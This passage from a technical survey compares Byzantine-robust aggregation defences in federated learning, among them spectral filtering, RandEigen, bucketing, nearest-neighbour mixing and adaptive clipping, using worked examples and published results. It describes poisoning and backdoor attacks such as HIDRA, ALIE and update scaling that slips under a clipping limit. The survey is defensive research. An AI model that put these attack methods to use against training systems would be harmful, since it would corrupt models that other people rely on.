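With adapters, Krum or the median therefore takes as little computation for a large language model as for a small image network. Adapters reduce the clients' computation much less, because each client still has to run every example through the whole frozen model and send the error signal back through most of it. The client skips only computing corrections for the frozen parameters, which is about a third of the arithmetic. The frozen model still occupies 14 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter.

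Training only a small final section, or head, saves more because the error signal does not have to pass through the frozen part. *FedRACE* (Yan, Yang and Du, 2025) describes this as a widely used way to cut computation and communication, but warns that it gives attackers new ways to poison updates and plant backdoors. Its defence combines a detector on the server with an extra network that refines the frozen model's output, so it also changes the model.

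### Why the strongest guarantees were expensive

The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, so small shifts like those in A Little Is Enough can add up across the whole model. The total distance grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a shift of 0.001 in each of 11 million parameters moves the model by a distance of 3.3.

Spectral aggregators examine all the parameters together. If several malicious updates lean the same way, they increase the variance in that direction, even when none of their individual values stands out. A typical spectral filter works as follows:

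1. It finds the direction in which the updates vary most.
2. It compares the variance in that direction with a threshold based on clean updates.
3. If the variance is too high, it removes or down-weights the updates that lie farthest out in that direction.
4. It repeats these steps until the variance falls below the threshold, then averages what remains.

The error is guaranteed to stay within a constant multiple of the honest updates' spread in their most variable direction, regardless of the number of model parameters, d. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) contrasts this with the median and trimmed mean, whose worst-case error on the same measure grows with √d.

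The standard way to find the direction is to build a covariance matrix, a table that records how each parameter varies with every other. For d parameters, it has d × d entries. ResNet-18 would need 121 trillion entries, which take up 484 TB, and even the 4.2 million adapter parameters would need 70 TB. The time for an exact calculation grows with d³. Choudhary and colleagues estimate about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. With cubic growth, ResNet-18 would take more than 6,000 years.

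For a moderate number of clients, however, the server does not need this matrix. However large d is, 100 updates can differ from their average in at most 99 independent directions. A 100 × 100 table of how the updates align with one another is therefore enough to find the most variable direction, and filling it takes about as much computation as Krum's distances. Choudhary and colleagues note that approximate methods run in roughly n²d operations. The d × d matrix is an obstacle when both n and d are large, but much less so for a round with 100 clients.

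The same fact narrows the advantage of the stronger guarantee. Allouah and colleagues proved a bound for the median that does not depend on d, because they compare the median's error with the honest updates' total spread over all directions. With 80 honest clients, the total squared spread is at most 79 times the squared spread in the most variable direction. On the spectral measure, the median's guarantee is therefore weaker by a factor of about nine, before constants, rather than by √d, which is 3,300 for ResNet-18.

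### What is lost by cutting the vector into chunks

Researchers who implemented spectral filters shrank the covariance matrix by cutting each update into chunks of 1,000 parameters, filtering each chunk separately and joining the results. Each 1,000 × 1,000 matrix takes only 4 MB, but ResNet-18 needs 11,000 of them, computed one after another.

Deciding separately in each chunk which updates to trust gives up the guarantee that made the method attractive. Each chunk's filter allows a small error, and these errors combine, so the possible total error again grows with √d. With 11,000 chunks, it is about 105 times the error allowed in one chunk. Processing a vector in blocks does not by itself cause this loss, as Krum shows.

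Choudhary and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this almost fully. They trained image classifiers with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and gave all the clients similar data, which normally makes attacks easier to spot. Against a chunked filter, their attack, HIDRA, cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 94% to 7%. Accuracy fell by 70 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and by 62 points on CIFAR-10. Two earlier attacks had little effect on the same filter. When the attacker could see only the malicious clients' own updates, accuracy still fell by 86 points on digits, but by only 26 on CIFAR-10.

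An operator who chose a chunked filter for its proven guarantee would have used far more computation than the median needs, and the guarantee would still have depended on d in the same way as the median's.

### A faster spectral aggregator

Lee and colleagues designed RandEigen to filter whole updates without the large matrix. It compresses each update by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the distances between updates. For ResNet-18, this reduces each update from 11 million numbers to about 1,600. RandEigen then finds the direction in which these short vectors vary most and removes updates at random, with a higher probability the farther out they lie. It stops when the variance settles, when it has made 2f passes, or when too few updates remain. It then averages the remaining updates at their original, full length.

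RandEigen checks whether the variance has settled, so it needs no threshold from clean data. This also removes the fixed target that HIDRA exploits. The operator still has to supply an estimate of the share of malicious clients.

Lee and colleagues compared it with two chunked filters on networks with about 260,000 parameters and 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The last two columns show accuracy on handwritten digits.

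| Aggregator | Seconds per aggregation | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under HIDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Under 0.01 | 94.5% | 10.0% |
| Chunked filters | 32–42 | 93.0–93.5% | 9.8–10.0% |
| RandEigen | 2.1–2.8 | 94.5% | 93.4% |

Over 100 rounds, RandEigen adds about four minutes and the chunked filters about an hour. Larger chunks would weaken the attack but take longer to process. Raising the chunk size from 1,000 to 5,000 parameters increased the time per training step from 35 to 263 seconds. RandEigen also protected BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters. Accuracy under HIDRA was 92.7% with RandEigen, compared with 43.7% with one of the chunked filters. Without an attack, RandEigen lowered BERT's accuracy by about two percentage points.

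Lee and colleagues describe RandEigen's running time as quasi-linear, meaning proportional to dn apart from logarithmic factors. Those factors matter here because compression takes about 1,600 multiplications and as many additions for every number in every update, or 3.6 trillion operations for 100 ResNet-18 updates. That is about 22 times as many as Krum needs to compute its distances, and RandEigen needs less computation than Krum only with more than 2,000 clients per round. Compression still takes less than a quarter of the minimum computation that the clients' training requires. The random matrix would take 71 GB if the server stored it whole, so an implementation for a network of this size has to generate it in pieces.

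The guarantee also has a large constant. The proof covers cases where fewer than one client in twelve is malicious, and it limits the expected error to √20 × (2/ε + 2) times the spread of honest updates in the most variable direction, where ε is the malicious share. With eight malicious clients out of 100, the multiple is about 121. The median's bound on the same measure is about ten, times a constant that the published comparison omits. The proof therefore does not show that RandEigen is safer than the median in a round of 100 clients. Neither do the experiments, because Lee and colleagues compared RandEigen only with the chunked filters and the plain average.

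RandEigen is also not quite the first aggregator of its kind, although Lee and colleagues suggest it is. Choudhary and colleagues had already listed two with near-linear running times in theory. One relies on a fast solver that they did not believe existed for large d, and the other requires knowing in advance how many directions the attackers have corrupted. RandEigen's main contribution is that it can be run in practice.

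### Engineering and tuning

Researchers rarely measure the cost of installing a defence. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues and FedSecurity both let users switch defences through a configuration setting, but a production system also needs testing, monitoring and a plan for when the defence rejects honest clients.

Tuning can take more effort than installation. FoolsGold failed to run in any of Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments because its settings did not suit the new task. An operator who adds a clipping limit or an estimate of f has to choose its value, and may have to choose again when the model or data changes.

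On phones, tuning also uses the clients' energy, because each trial is a full training run on their devices. Yousefpour and colleagues estimate that a single run emits 5–20 kg of CO₂ equivalent and expect repeated experiments and retraining to bring the total to several tonnes. They also found that settings with similar accuracy could differ 200-fold in emissions. A badly tuned defence could therefore use much more energy on the clients' devices than the server uses to run it.

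### Where lightness matters most

A consortium of 20 hospitals training ResNet-18 has little reason to limit memory use or computation on the server. Its 20 updates fit in 0.9 GB, and Krum can compare them in only about 6 billion operations. If the members have proper servers, they can also do some extra training, but each would have to install and maintain the new software.

With very large models, server memory and data transfer become the main constraints. The consortium can train adapters, or choose a rule such as norm clipping that handles one update at a time and adds it to a running total. Rules that compare updates can still work for a full seven-billion-parameter model, but they need fast storage and take several minutes per round.

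Keeping a defence light matters most on phones, where client-side computation and communication cause almost all the emissions and slow devices drop out. The server has capacity to spare, since a round with 1,000 phones and ResNet-18 needs only 44 GB of memory and about 16 trillion operations for Krum. But phone users also have the most reason to want secure aggregation, which rules out Krum, the median and RandEigen even when the server has the capacity to run them.

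## Mixing updates before they are combined

Robust aggregation rules do worst when honest clients' updates differ from one another. In pre-aggregation by averaging, the server replaces the updates with averages of several updates before the existing rule runs. These averages usually lie closer together than the original updates.

Most later work builds on two such steps: bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed in 2020, and nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), which Allouah and colleagues proposed in 2023.

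### Bucketing

In bucketing, the server shuffles the n updates, cuts the shuffled list into groups of s, called buckets, and passes the average of each bucket to the aggregation rule. Suppose five clients send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the last one is malicious (f = 1), and s = 2. The honest average is 2.5. One shuffle gives:

- 3 and 1, which average 2
- 100 and 4, which average 52
- 2 on its own

The median of 2, 52 and 2 is 2. Another shuffle gives 1.5, 3.5 and 100, with a median of 3.5. Over all possible shuffles, the result ranges from 2 to 4 and averages about 3.1. The ordinary median of the five numbers is 3, so bucketing does no better here.

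Bucketing does much better when honest clients fall into distinct groups. In the earlier example, with eleven honest clients at −1 and ten at +1, the median was −1, while the mean was about −0.05. In buckets of two, many pairs contain one client from each group and average 0, so the median of the bucket averages is 0 after almost any shuffle.

Karimireddy and colleagues found similar gains in training. On heterogeneous data with no attackers, buckets of two raised the digit recogniser's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6% with the median and from 89.9% to 93.3% with Krum. Under the mimic attack, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 78.6% with the median and from 37.3% to 53.2% with Krum, but both remained below the 92.7% reached by the undefended average.

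Bucketing can increase the malicious share of the vectors being combined by up to a factor of s, the bucket size. One malicious update is enough to control the average of its whole bucket, so if every malicious update lands in a different bucket, the number of bad vectors stays the same while the total number shrinks by a factor of s. With 17 clients, four of them malicious, buckets of two leave nine vectors, of which up to four are bad, so the share can rise from 24% to 44%. A random shuffle puts the four malicious updates in four different buckets about 66% of the time. Buckets of three would leave six vectors, of which up to four are bad, and no rule works when most of the vectors are bad. For n clients, f of them malicious, the bucket size should therefore be at most n/(2f), rounded down, which is two in this case.

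The reduction in disagreement also holds only on average over shuffles. Allouah and colleagues point out that a shuffle can put matching updates in the same bucket. If four honest clients send 1, 1, 4 and 4, and the buckets are (1, 1) and (4, 4), the averages are as far apart as before. Training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds, so some shuffles will be unlucky.

Bucketing has one advantage for privacy. The server needs only the bucket averages, so it could run secure aggregation separately inside each bucket. With s = 2, however, each update is averaged with only one other, so a malicious client could subtract its own update to recover the honest client's.

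### Nearest-neighbour mixing

NNM involves no randomness. For each update, the server finds the n − f updates closest to it, counting the update itself, and replaces it with their average. With 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 and f = 1, each number becomes the average of its four nearest:

| Original | Four nearest | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 |
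| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 100, 4, 3, 2 | 27.25 |

The median of the replacements is 2.5, which equals the average of the honest updates, and Krum would return the same value. Krum normally keeps only one client's update, but after NNM the vector it selects is already an average of n − f updates.

NNM still needs a robust rule after it to remove the bad replacement. The plain average of the replacements is 7.45, and it would be about 50,000 if the malicious client sent a million instead of 100.

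An attacker can exploit the mixing by staying close to the honest updates. If the fifth client sends 4.5 instead of 100, the replacements for 1 and 2 are still 2.5, but those for 3, 4 and 4.5 are all 3.375, because their nearest neighbours include 4.5 rather than 1. The median is then 3.375, compared with 3 without NNM. Mixing has brought the honest updates closer together, but it has also shifted their average towards the attacker's value.

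Like Krum, NNM compares every pair of updates, so it cannot be used with secure aggregation. Unlike bucketing, it returns as many vectors as it receives, so the number of malicious vectors and their share stay the same.

### A measure of robustness

To compare rules with and without mixing, Allouah and colleagues defined (f, κ)-robustness, the formal version of the worst-case ratio described earlier for MultiKrum. A rule F has this property if, for any n vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them,

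‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

Here x̄_S is the average of the vectors in S, and |S| is their number. The squared error is at most κ times the spread of the vectors in S, so a smaller κ means a more accurate rule. The condition must hold for every possible S because the server does not know which clients are honest.

The median of the five numbers above is 3. If S is 1, 2, 3 and 4, the squared error is 0.25 and the spread is 1.25, a ratio of 0.2. But the client that sent 1 could be the malicious one, and the client that sent 100 could be honest with very unusual data. S is then 2, 3, 4 and 100, and the ratio is 0.33, so κ must be at least 0.33.

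The value of κ limits how well the model can be trained. Allouah and colleagues consider clients that each send a gradient, the vector that shows how the client's error changes with each parameter. At a perfectly trained model, the honest clients' average gradient is zero. They prove that the squared length of this average gradient at the final model is at most 4κG², which more rounds do not reduce, plus a term that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. G² is an upper limit on heterogeneity, measured as the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average.

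### The error that no method can avoid

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), the limit mentioned earlier. To prove this, suppose n − f clients send 0 and f clients send 1. If the clients that sent 1 are malicious, the honest clients all sent 0, so their spread is zero and the rule must return exactly 0. But the malicious clients could instead be f of those that sent 0. The server receives the same numbers, so it returns 0 again, although the honest average is now f/(n − f). Dividing the square of this error by the honest clients' spread gives f/(n − 2f).

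The same ambiguity limits every training method, whatever aggregation rule it uses. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the final error must grow in proportion to the malicious share and the heterogeneity. Allouah and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the squared length of the honest gradient at the final model is at least (G²/4) × f/(n − 2f). With four malicious clients out of 17, this lower bound is G²/9.

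A later version of the bound also limits the number of attackers. It adds a quantity, B, for disagreement that grows with the length of the average gradient. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) states that no method can guarantee anything once the malicious share of clients reaches 1/(2 + B²). If B² is 2, the limit is a quarter of the clients instead of half.

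These worst cases can be avoided if the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data perfectly. The honest clients' gradients then all become zero at the same point, so they differ less and less as training proceeds. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the true optimum, as long as the share of malicious clients is small enough given how much the honest gradients still differ.

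### When the NNM guarantee is an improvement

The central result about NNM is that it turns a rule with coefficient κ into one with a coefficient of at most

κ′ = 8f / (n − f) · (κ + 1)

The proof compares an honest client's n − f nearest updates with the n − f honest updates. Both sets have the same size, so at most f malicious updates can replace honest ones. Those malicious updates must also be fairly close to the client's own update, or they would not be among its nearest. The average squared distance, over the honest clients, between a mixed update and the original honest average is therefore at most 8f/(n − f) times the original spread. The aggregation rule adds its own error. The "+1" accounts for the shift that mixing causes in the honest average, which the attacker who sent 4.5 exploited.

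This matters most when attackers are rare. Krum, the median and the geometric median have a κ of at least one third no matter how few attackers there are. With one malicious client out of 1,000, the proven coefficient for Krum is about 6, and NNM reduces it to 0.06.

With 17 clients, four of them malicious, the formula gives no improvement at all. The factor 8f/(n − f) is then 2.46, so κ′ is always larger than κ. The table uses the exact coefficients from the appendix by Allouah and colleagues, who analyse a slight variant of Krum:

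| Rule, 17 clients | κ alone, f = 4 | κ′ with NNM, f = 4 | κ alone, f = 1 | κ′ with NNM, f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 8.7 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Median or geometric median | 8.3 | 23.0 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.9 | 11.9 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Lowest possible | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The formula guarantees an improvement for Krum and the two medians only if fewer than about one client in ten is malicious. It never guarantees one for the trimmed mean, because that rule's coefficient already shrinks as the number of attackers falls.

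These coefficients are all upper limits, so NNM can increase a rule's coefficient without making the rule worse. The case for using NNM against four attackers out of 17 therefore has to come from experiments. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge this gap between theory and experiment for the trimmed mean, which NNM improved considerably in their tests, and suggest that an average-case analysis might explain it.

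### The 2023 experiments

Allouah and colleagues tested that case on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The 17 clients, four of them malicious, held very different mixes of digits (α = 0.1). The clients trained a small image network for 800 steps, and the researchers repeated each test five times.

The malicious clients used five attacks, one per test. Three of them were sign flipping, mimic and A Little Is Enough (ALIE), the small-shift attack. In label flipping, they trained on wrong labels. In Fall of Empires, they sent a vector pointing against the average honest update. The table shows each defence's accuracy under the attack that hurt it most:

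| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0% accuracy, and random guessing would score about 10%. Worst-case accuracy is a sensible measure because an operator cannot know which attack to expect. NNM had the highest worst-case accuracy with all four rules, and with Krum, the median and the trimmed mean it also had the highest accuracy under every attack.

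With the geometric median the result was mixed:

| Attack | Geometric median alone | With bucketing | With NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE | 92.0% | 39.8% | 81.3% |
| Fall of Empires | 65.6% | 44.7% | 75.3% |
| Label flipping | 93.9% | 96.2% | 94.2% |
| Sign flipping | 57.9% | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| Mimic | 96.9% | 97.7% | 97.2% |

NNM was best only under Fall of Empires. Under ALIE, NNM lowered accuracy by almost 11 percentage points and bucketing lowered it by 52. ALIE hides malicious updates within the range of the honest ones, which is also how the attacker who sent 4.5 gained from the mixing. But the results varied a lot between repetitions, with a standard deviation of nine points for NNM under ALIE, so the exact gap is uncertain.

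Bucketing scored the same with the median and the trimmed mean because, with nine buckets, trimming four values at each end leaves only the middle one, which is the median.

In a CIFAR-10 test with two malicious clients out of 17, Allouah and colleagues also measured how far the combined update was from the average of the honest updates at each step, relative to the spread of the honest updates. This error was consistently smaller and steadier with NNM than with bucketing.

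NNM was less of a drop-in module than these tests suggest, for several reasons. Unlike FedAvg clients, the clients sent their momentum, a running average of their recent gradients, after every small batch, so an operator who wanted the same set-up would have to change the clients' code. The accuracies are the highest that each model reached at any point in training, not the final ones. All five attacks try to lower accuracy, so the tests don't measure how well NNM defends against backdoors.

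The 2024 clipping paper reports that the 2023 experiments also shortened long gradients to a fixed length before aggregation. Four of the NNM paper's authors wrote the 2024 paper, which also tested NNM without this clipping. With ten honest clients, one malicious client and α = 0.1, worst-case accuracy on digits fell below 65% when NNM was followed by the trimmed mean or the geometric median. On an even more unequal split, accuracy was about 15%.

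On CIFAR-10, with one malicious client out of 17, the worst-case results for NNM with four different rules were:

| Heterogeneity | NNM without clipping | Plain averaging, no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2 | 41–52% | 76.5% |
| α = 0.075 | 14–41% | 70% |

With one attacker out of 17, the formula does guarantee a smaller coefficient κ for Krum and the medians. But the error limit is κ times the heterogeneity, and these clients differ so much that an attack can still ruin the model within that limit. Adaptive clipping, which sets the length limit from the updates themselves, recovered much of the loss.

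A robust rule may also be the wrong choice if malicious clients can only mislabel their data and otherwise train as instructed. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that plain averaging has a smaller worst-case error than leading robust rules in this case if the data is heterogeneous enough. Wrong labels can shift an update by only a limited amount, but a robust rule still discards updates from honest clients with rare data. The experiments with NNM included label flipping but tested plain averaging only without attackers, so they cannot show whether NNM outperforms plain averaging against mislabelling.

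### When the guess for f is wrong

Unlike the median, NNM needs an estimate of f, the number of malicious clients, and an estimate that is too low can make the result worse than using the median alone. Suppose five clients send 1, 2, 3, 100 and 100, where the last two are malicious, but the operator sets f = 1. NNM then averages each update with its three nearest neighbours. Since only three updates are honest, every average of four includes at least one 100. The three honest updates are each replaced by 26.5, which is also the median of all five replacements. Without NNM, the median would have been 3. With the correct setting, f = 2, NNM followed by the median returns 2, the average of the honest updates.

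Bucketing has the same weakness, because the safe bucket size depends on f. An operator who expects two malicious clients out of 17 can use buckets of four, which leave five vectors. If four clients are actually malicious, they can control four of the five.

Setting f above the true number of dishonest clients reduces accuracy. In the example with eleven clients at −1 and ten at +1, suppose the operator sets f = 5 although all 21 are honest. NNM followed by the median then returns −0.375. This is much closer to the true mean of −0.05 than the median alone, which returns −1, but not as close as bucketing, which returns 0.

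*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) derives how the operator's guess affects the error in general. If the guess f̂ is below the true number of attackers f, the error can be arbitrarily large. If it is at least f, no rule built to tolerate f̂ attackers among n clients can have a coefficient below f̂/(n − f − f̂). NNM followed by Krum stays within 84 times this lower limit, so the limit has the right form, although the constant is large. With 17 clients and four attackers, raising the guess from four to eight increases the limit from 0.44 to 1.6.

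Chen and colleagues tested wrong guesses on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, using the trimmed mean without NNM. The malicious clients sent random noise.

| Guess (f̂) | No attackers, α = 0.1 | Four attackers, α = 0.1 | Four attackers, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

When there were four attackers, assuming three ruined the model, even though the attack was crude. Assuming seven lowered performance by less than two percentage points when clients had similar data, but by 11 points when they did not. An operator should therefore guess high, and accept a larger loss in heterogeneous systems, which need mixing most.

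### How mixing has fared since

By 2025, researchers treated NNM as stronger than bucketing. *ProDiGy* (2025), which proposes a different defence for heterogeneous data, describes NNM as slower than bucketing but better at improving robustness. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) builds NNM into a scheme designed to show the server only the final aggregate. This would remove one of NNM's main drawbacks, but it requires a special protocol in place of the ordinary exchange between clients and server.

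*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) extends the original guarantee for NNM to a version of (f, κ)-robustness that uses distances instead of squared distances.

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, show that NNM belongs to a larger family of mixing steps. The family comes from decentralised learning, where clients average with their neighbours without a server. One member halves the factor in the guarantee from 8f/(n − f) to 4f/(n − f), so mixing can improve the guarantee when up to about one client in five is malicious, instead of one in nine. Four malicious clients out of 17 is still too many, because the limit for Krum is 11.9 with this mixing step and 8.7 without it.

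In the same paper, Gaucher and colleagues analyse a Huber estimator, which may make mixing unnecessary. This rule treats nearby updates as an average would and limits the influence of distant ones. After enough iterations, its coefficient approaches 2f/(n − 3f), or 1.6 for four malicious clients out of 17, which is far below any of the guarantees for NNM in that case. The server does not need to compare every pair of updates, but it still needs an estimate of f.

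*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) is more critical of pre-aggregation. It argues that the extra step adds computation and can reduce the share of malicious clients that a rule tolerates, and that NNM helps only when the share of malicious clients is small. The loss of tolerance clearly applies to bucketing, which can multiply the malicious share. The claim about NNM matches its proven guarantee but not the 2023 experiments, in which NNM helped most rules when four of the 17 clients were malicious.

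## Clipping updates and adding noise

Norm clipping is simpler than mixing, because the server handles one update at a time and checks only its length. If an update is longer than a limit C, the server scales it down to length C, and otherwise it leaves the update alone:

clip_C(u) = min(1, C / ‖u‖) · u

Here ‖u‖ is the norm, or length, of the update u: the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates.

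Suppose a model has two parameters and the clipping threshold C is 10. An honest client sends the update (3, 4), which has length 5 and passes unchanged. A malicious client sends (60, −80), which has length 100, so the server multiplies it by 0.1 to get (6, −8). The clipped update has the same direction, but it shifts an average over ten clients by a length of 1 instead of 10.

If the server clips each update to norm C and weights all n clients equally, f malicious clients can shift the average by at most fC/n per round. This weakens the model-replacement attack, which depends on scaling up an update. Clipping also limits other attacks, since Lee and colleagues note that many poisoning attacks produce gradients much longer than clean ones.

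Clipping does nothing against a malicious client that sends (−3, −4), the honest update reversed. ALIE's small shifts can also pass, and they add up over hundreds of rounds if they push in the same direction. Lee and colleagues warn that an attack on their own aggregator might likewise barely bias any single step and still reach its goal.

### From private training to backdoors

In 2018, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* tested whether clipping and random noise, both already used in private federated training, would also stop a backdoor. Tight clipping limits and heavy noise did stop it, but they also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. With less severe settings, the attack still worked when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients in a round. Clipping weakened the attack more than noise did, because a backdoored model lies far from the global model.

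Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, gave up the privacy guarantee and looked for settings that would stop the attack without much loss of accuracy. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. One malicious client took part in every round and tried to make the model classify certain people's 7s as 1s.

An attacker who knows the limit on update length can train the backdoor while keeping its update very short, then multiply the update by 30 to cancel the averaging, so that it arrives just within the limit. Before scaling, the update can be at most 0.33 long under a limit of 10, 0.17 under a limit of 5 and 0.1 under a limit of 3. In tests against this attacker, a limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not stop it.

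In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the useful range for C was narrow. The server could find that range only by knowing how long honest updates usually are. Sun and colleagues also note that their attacker may not have been the strongest possible, since it could have searched directly for the most harmful update of the permitted length.

Their result does not hold for every task. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) tried a limit of 10 on a model trained on Reddit comments, and three backdoors still succeeded 60–70% of the time.

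### Adding a little noise

After clipping, some defences add Gaussian noise, a small random number, to every parameter. Sun and colleagues found that this helped against the backdoor that had survived a clipping limit of 5, without hurting overall performance much. In the 2020 study, noise lowered the backdoor's success rate from 26% to 14% on one task, from 43% to about 35% on a set of tweets, and from 62% to 57% for one of the Reddit backdoors.

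This method is often called weak differential privacy, which is misleading because differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the published model would look almost the same if any one client had not taken part. To provide this guarantee, the operator sets the noise in proportion to C/n, the most that one client can contribute to the average, and adds up the privacy loss over all rounds.

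Private training typically uses noise with a standard deviation of at least about C/n, which is 0.17 with C = 5 and n = 30 clients. Sun and colleagues used 0.025, about a seventh as much if the server adds it to the average. (Their graph gives 0.025 as the standard deviation, but their text gives it as the variance, which would make the standard deviation 0.16.) They chose the amount of noise to stop the attack, not to protect privacy. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* concludes that noise this weak gives participants no reasonable privacy protection.

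Noise strong enough to guarantee differential privacy can stop more backdoors. In the same study, local differential privacy, where each client adds noise before sending anything, cut the three backdoor success rates on Reddit to 43–55%. But on another task it lowered ordinary accuracy to 62%, well below the accuracy with clipping or weak noise.

### Why a fixed limit is fragile

Many systems clip updates and then apply a robust rule such as the median. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2024 clipping paper, proves that clipping at a fixed limit breaks the rule's (f, κ)-robustness. This property guarantees that the rule's error stays in proportion to the spread of the honest updates.

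The proof needs only one example. Suppose the clipping threshold C is 10 and every honest client sends (12, 16), which has length 20. The honest updates have no spread, so a robust rule must return (12, 16). But clipping turns each one into (6, 8), and the rule returns that instead. The error is 10 and the spread is zero, so no value of κ is large enough. The same argument works for any fixed C, because honest updates can always be twice as long as C.

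Clipping does little harm in this example because the model still moves in the right direction, only half as far. It does more damage when clients differ. Suppose nine clients send −1 for some parameter and one client with unusual data sends +9. The average is 0, so the parameter is already at the best compromise between them. Clipping at C = 1 reduces the unusual client's update to +1, and the average becomes −0.8. The server then keeps moving the model away from that client, even though nobody is attacking. The median would be slightly worse, at −1.

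The right limit also changes during training. Honest gradients normally shrink as the model improves, but Allouah and colleagues observed that these gradients grow when data differs greatly between clients and an attack is damaging the model. A limit that previously shortened only outliers then shortens honest gradients too.

The researchers tested fixed clipping limits (C) on handwritten digits with 15 clients, using NNM followed by the trimmed mean. With three malicious clients and α = 0.1, C = 2 was the best of four limits. With four malicious clients, the worst-case accuracy for C = 2 fell below 50%. They also tested an extreme split, sorting the images by digit before dividing them among the honest clients. There, C = 2 was the best fixed limit against sign flipping, but training collapsed under label flipping. An operator cannot tune C for these cases because the server has no access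 to the clients' data and the attack is not known in advance.

### Adaptive Robust Clipping

Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC), which Allouah and colleagues propose, sets a new limit in every round from the updates themselves. The operator supplies f, and the server then does the following:

1. It measures the length of each of the n updates and sorts them from longest to shortest.
2. It computes k = ⌊2(f/n)(n − f)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
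3. It shortens the k longest updates to the length of the next one.
4. It passes all n updates to the existing mixing step or aggregation rule.

Suppose ten clients send updates of lengths 40, 12, 9, 7, 6, 6, 5, 4, 4 and 3, and f = 2. Then 2 × 0.2 × 8 = 3.2, so k = 3. The limit is the fourth-longest length, 7, and the server shortens the updates of length 40, 12 and 9 to 7. Even if the malicious clients had sent updates of length one million, the limit would be no higher than the length of an honest client's update.

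That holds because k is never smaller than f. At most two of the four longest updates in the example can be malicious, so two or more honest ones are at least as long as the limit. Allouah and colleagues considered multipliers between 0 and 2 in the formula for k and chose 2 because it worked best in their experiments. With a multiplier of 1, k would be 1 in this example, and two malicious clients could set the limit by sending the two longest updates.

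The number k is also always smaller than n − f, the number of honest clients, so some honest updates keep their full length, which avoids the failure of fixed clipping. If all eight honest clients send the same update, at least one of those updates is at or below the limit. Since they all have the same length, ARC leaves them all unchanged.

### What ARC guarantees and costs

If a rule has coefficient κ, then ARC followed by that rule has a coefficient of at most

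κ + 2f / (n − 2f)

With ten clients, two of them malicious, ARC adds at most 0.67 to the coefficient κ. Since no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), the new coefficient is at most three times the old one. On this measure, ARC can make the guarantee somewhat worse but never improves it.

ARC ensures that the combined update is never longer than the longest honest one, which robust rules alone do not guarantee. Suppose two honest clients send (0, 1) and (1, 0), and a malicious client sends (1, 1). Without ARC, the median is (1, 1), which has length 1.41, although both honest updates have length 1. ARC shortens the malicious update to (0.71, 0.71), and the median then has length 1.

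This limits how fast an attacker can push the model into a region where gradients are large. Allouah and colleagues use this limit to prove that, if the honest gradients are small enough at the start, ARC can beat the lower bound on error that applies to training from an arbitrary starting point. The improvement appears only when the malicious share is close to 1/(2 + B²), the level at which guarantees otherwise fail. With fewer than 640 clients, the improvement applies to at most one value of f. The experiments used no more than 39 clients, so the theorem does not explain most of their gains.

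ARC needs little computation. Measuring the lengths of 100 ResNet-18 updates takes about 2.2 billion operations, compared with roughly 250 billion for NNM, and sorting 100 numbers takes almost no time. It needs more memory than fixed clipping, however, because the server cannot set the limit until it has all the lengths. The simplest implementation therefore stores every update until the last one arrives.

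Under secure aggregation, ARC would need more than the proofs of bounded norm described earlier, because the server would also have to compare the updates' lengths.

### Fixed limits compared with ARC

Allouah and colleagues compared ARC with fixed limits on CIFAR-10. Nine clients, two of them malicious, trained ResNet-18 on moderately unequal data (α = 1), and the server used NNM and the trimmed mean. The table shows the highest accuracy each model reached during training:

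| Attack | C = 0.5 | C = 5 | C = 50 | No clipping | ARC |
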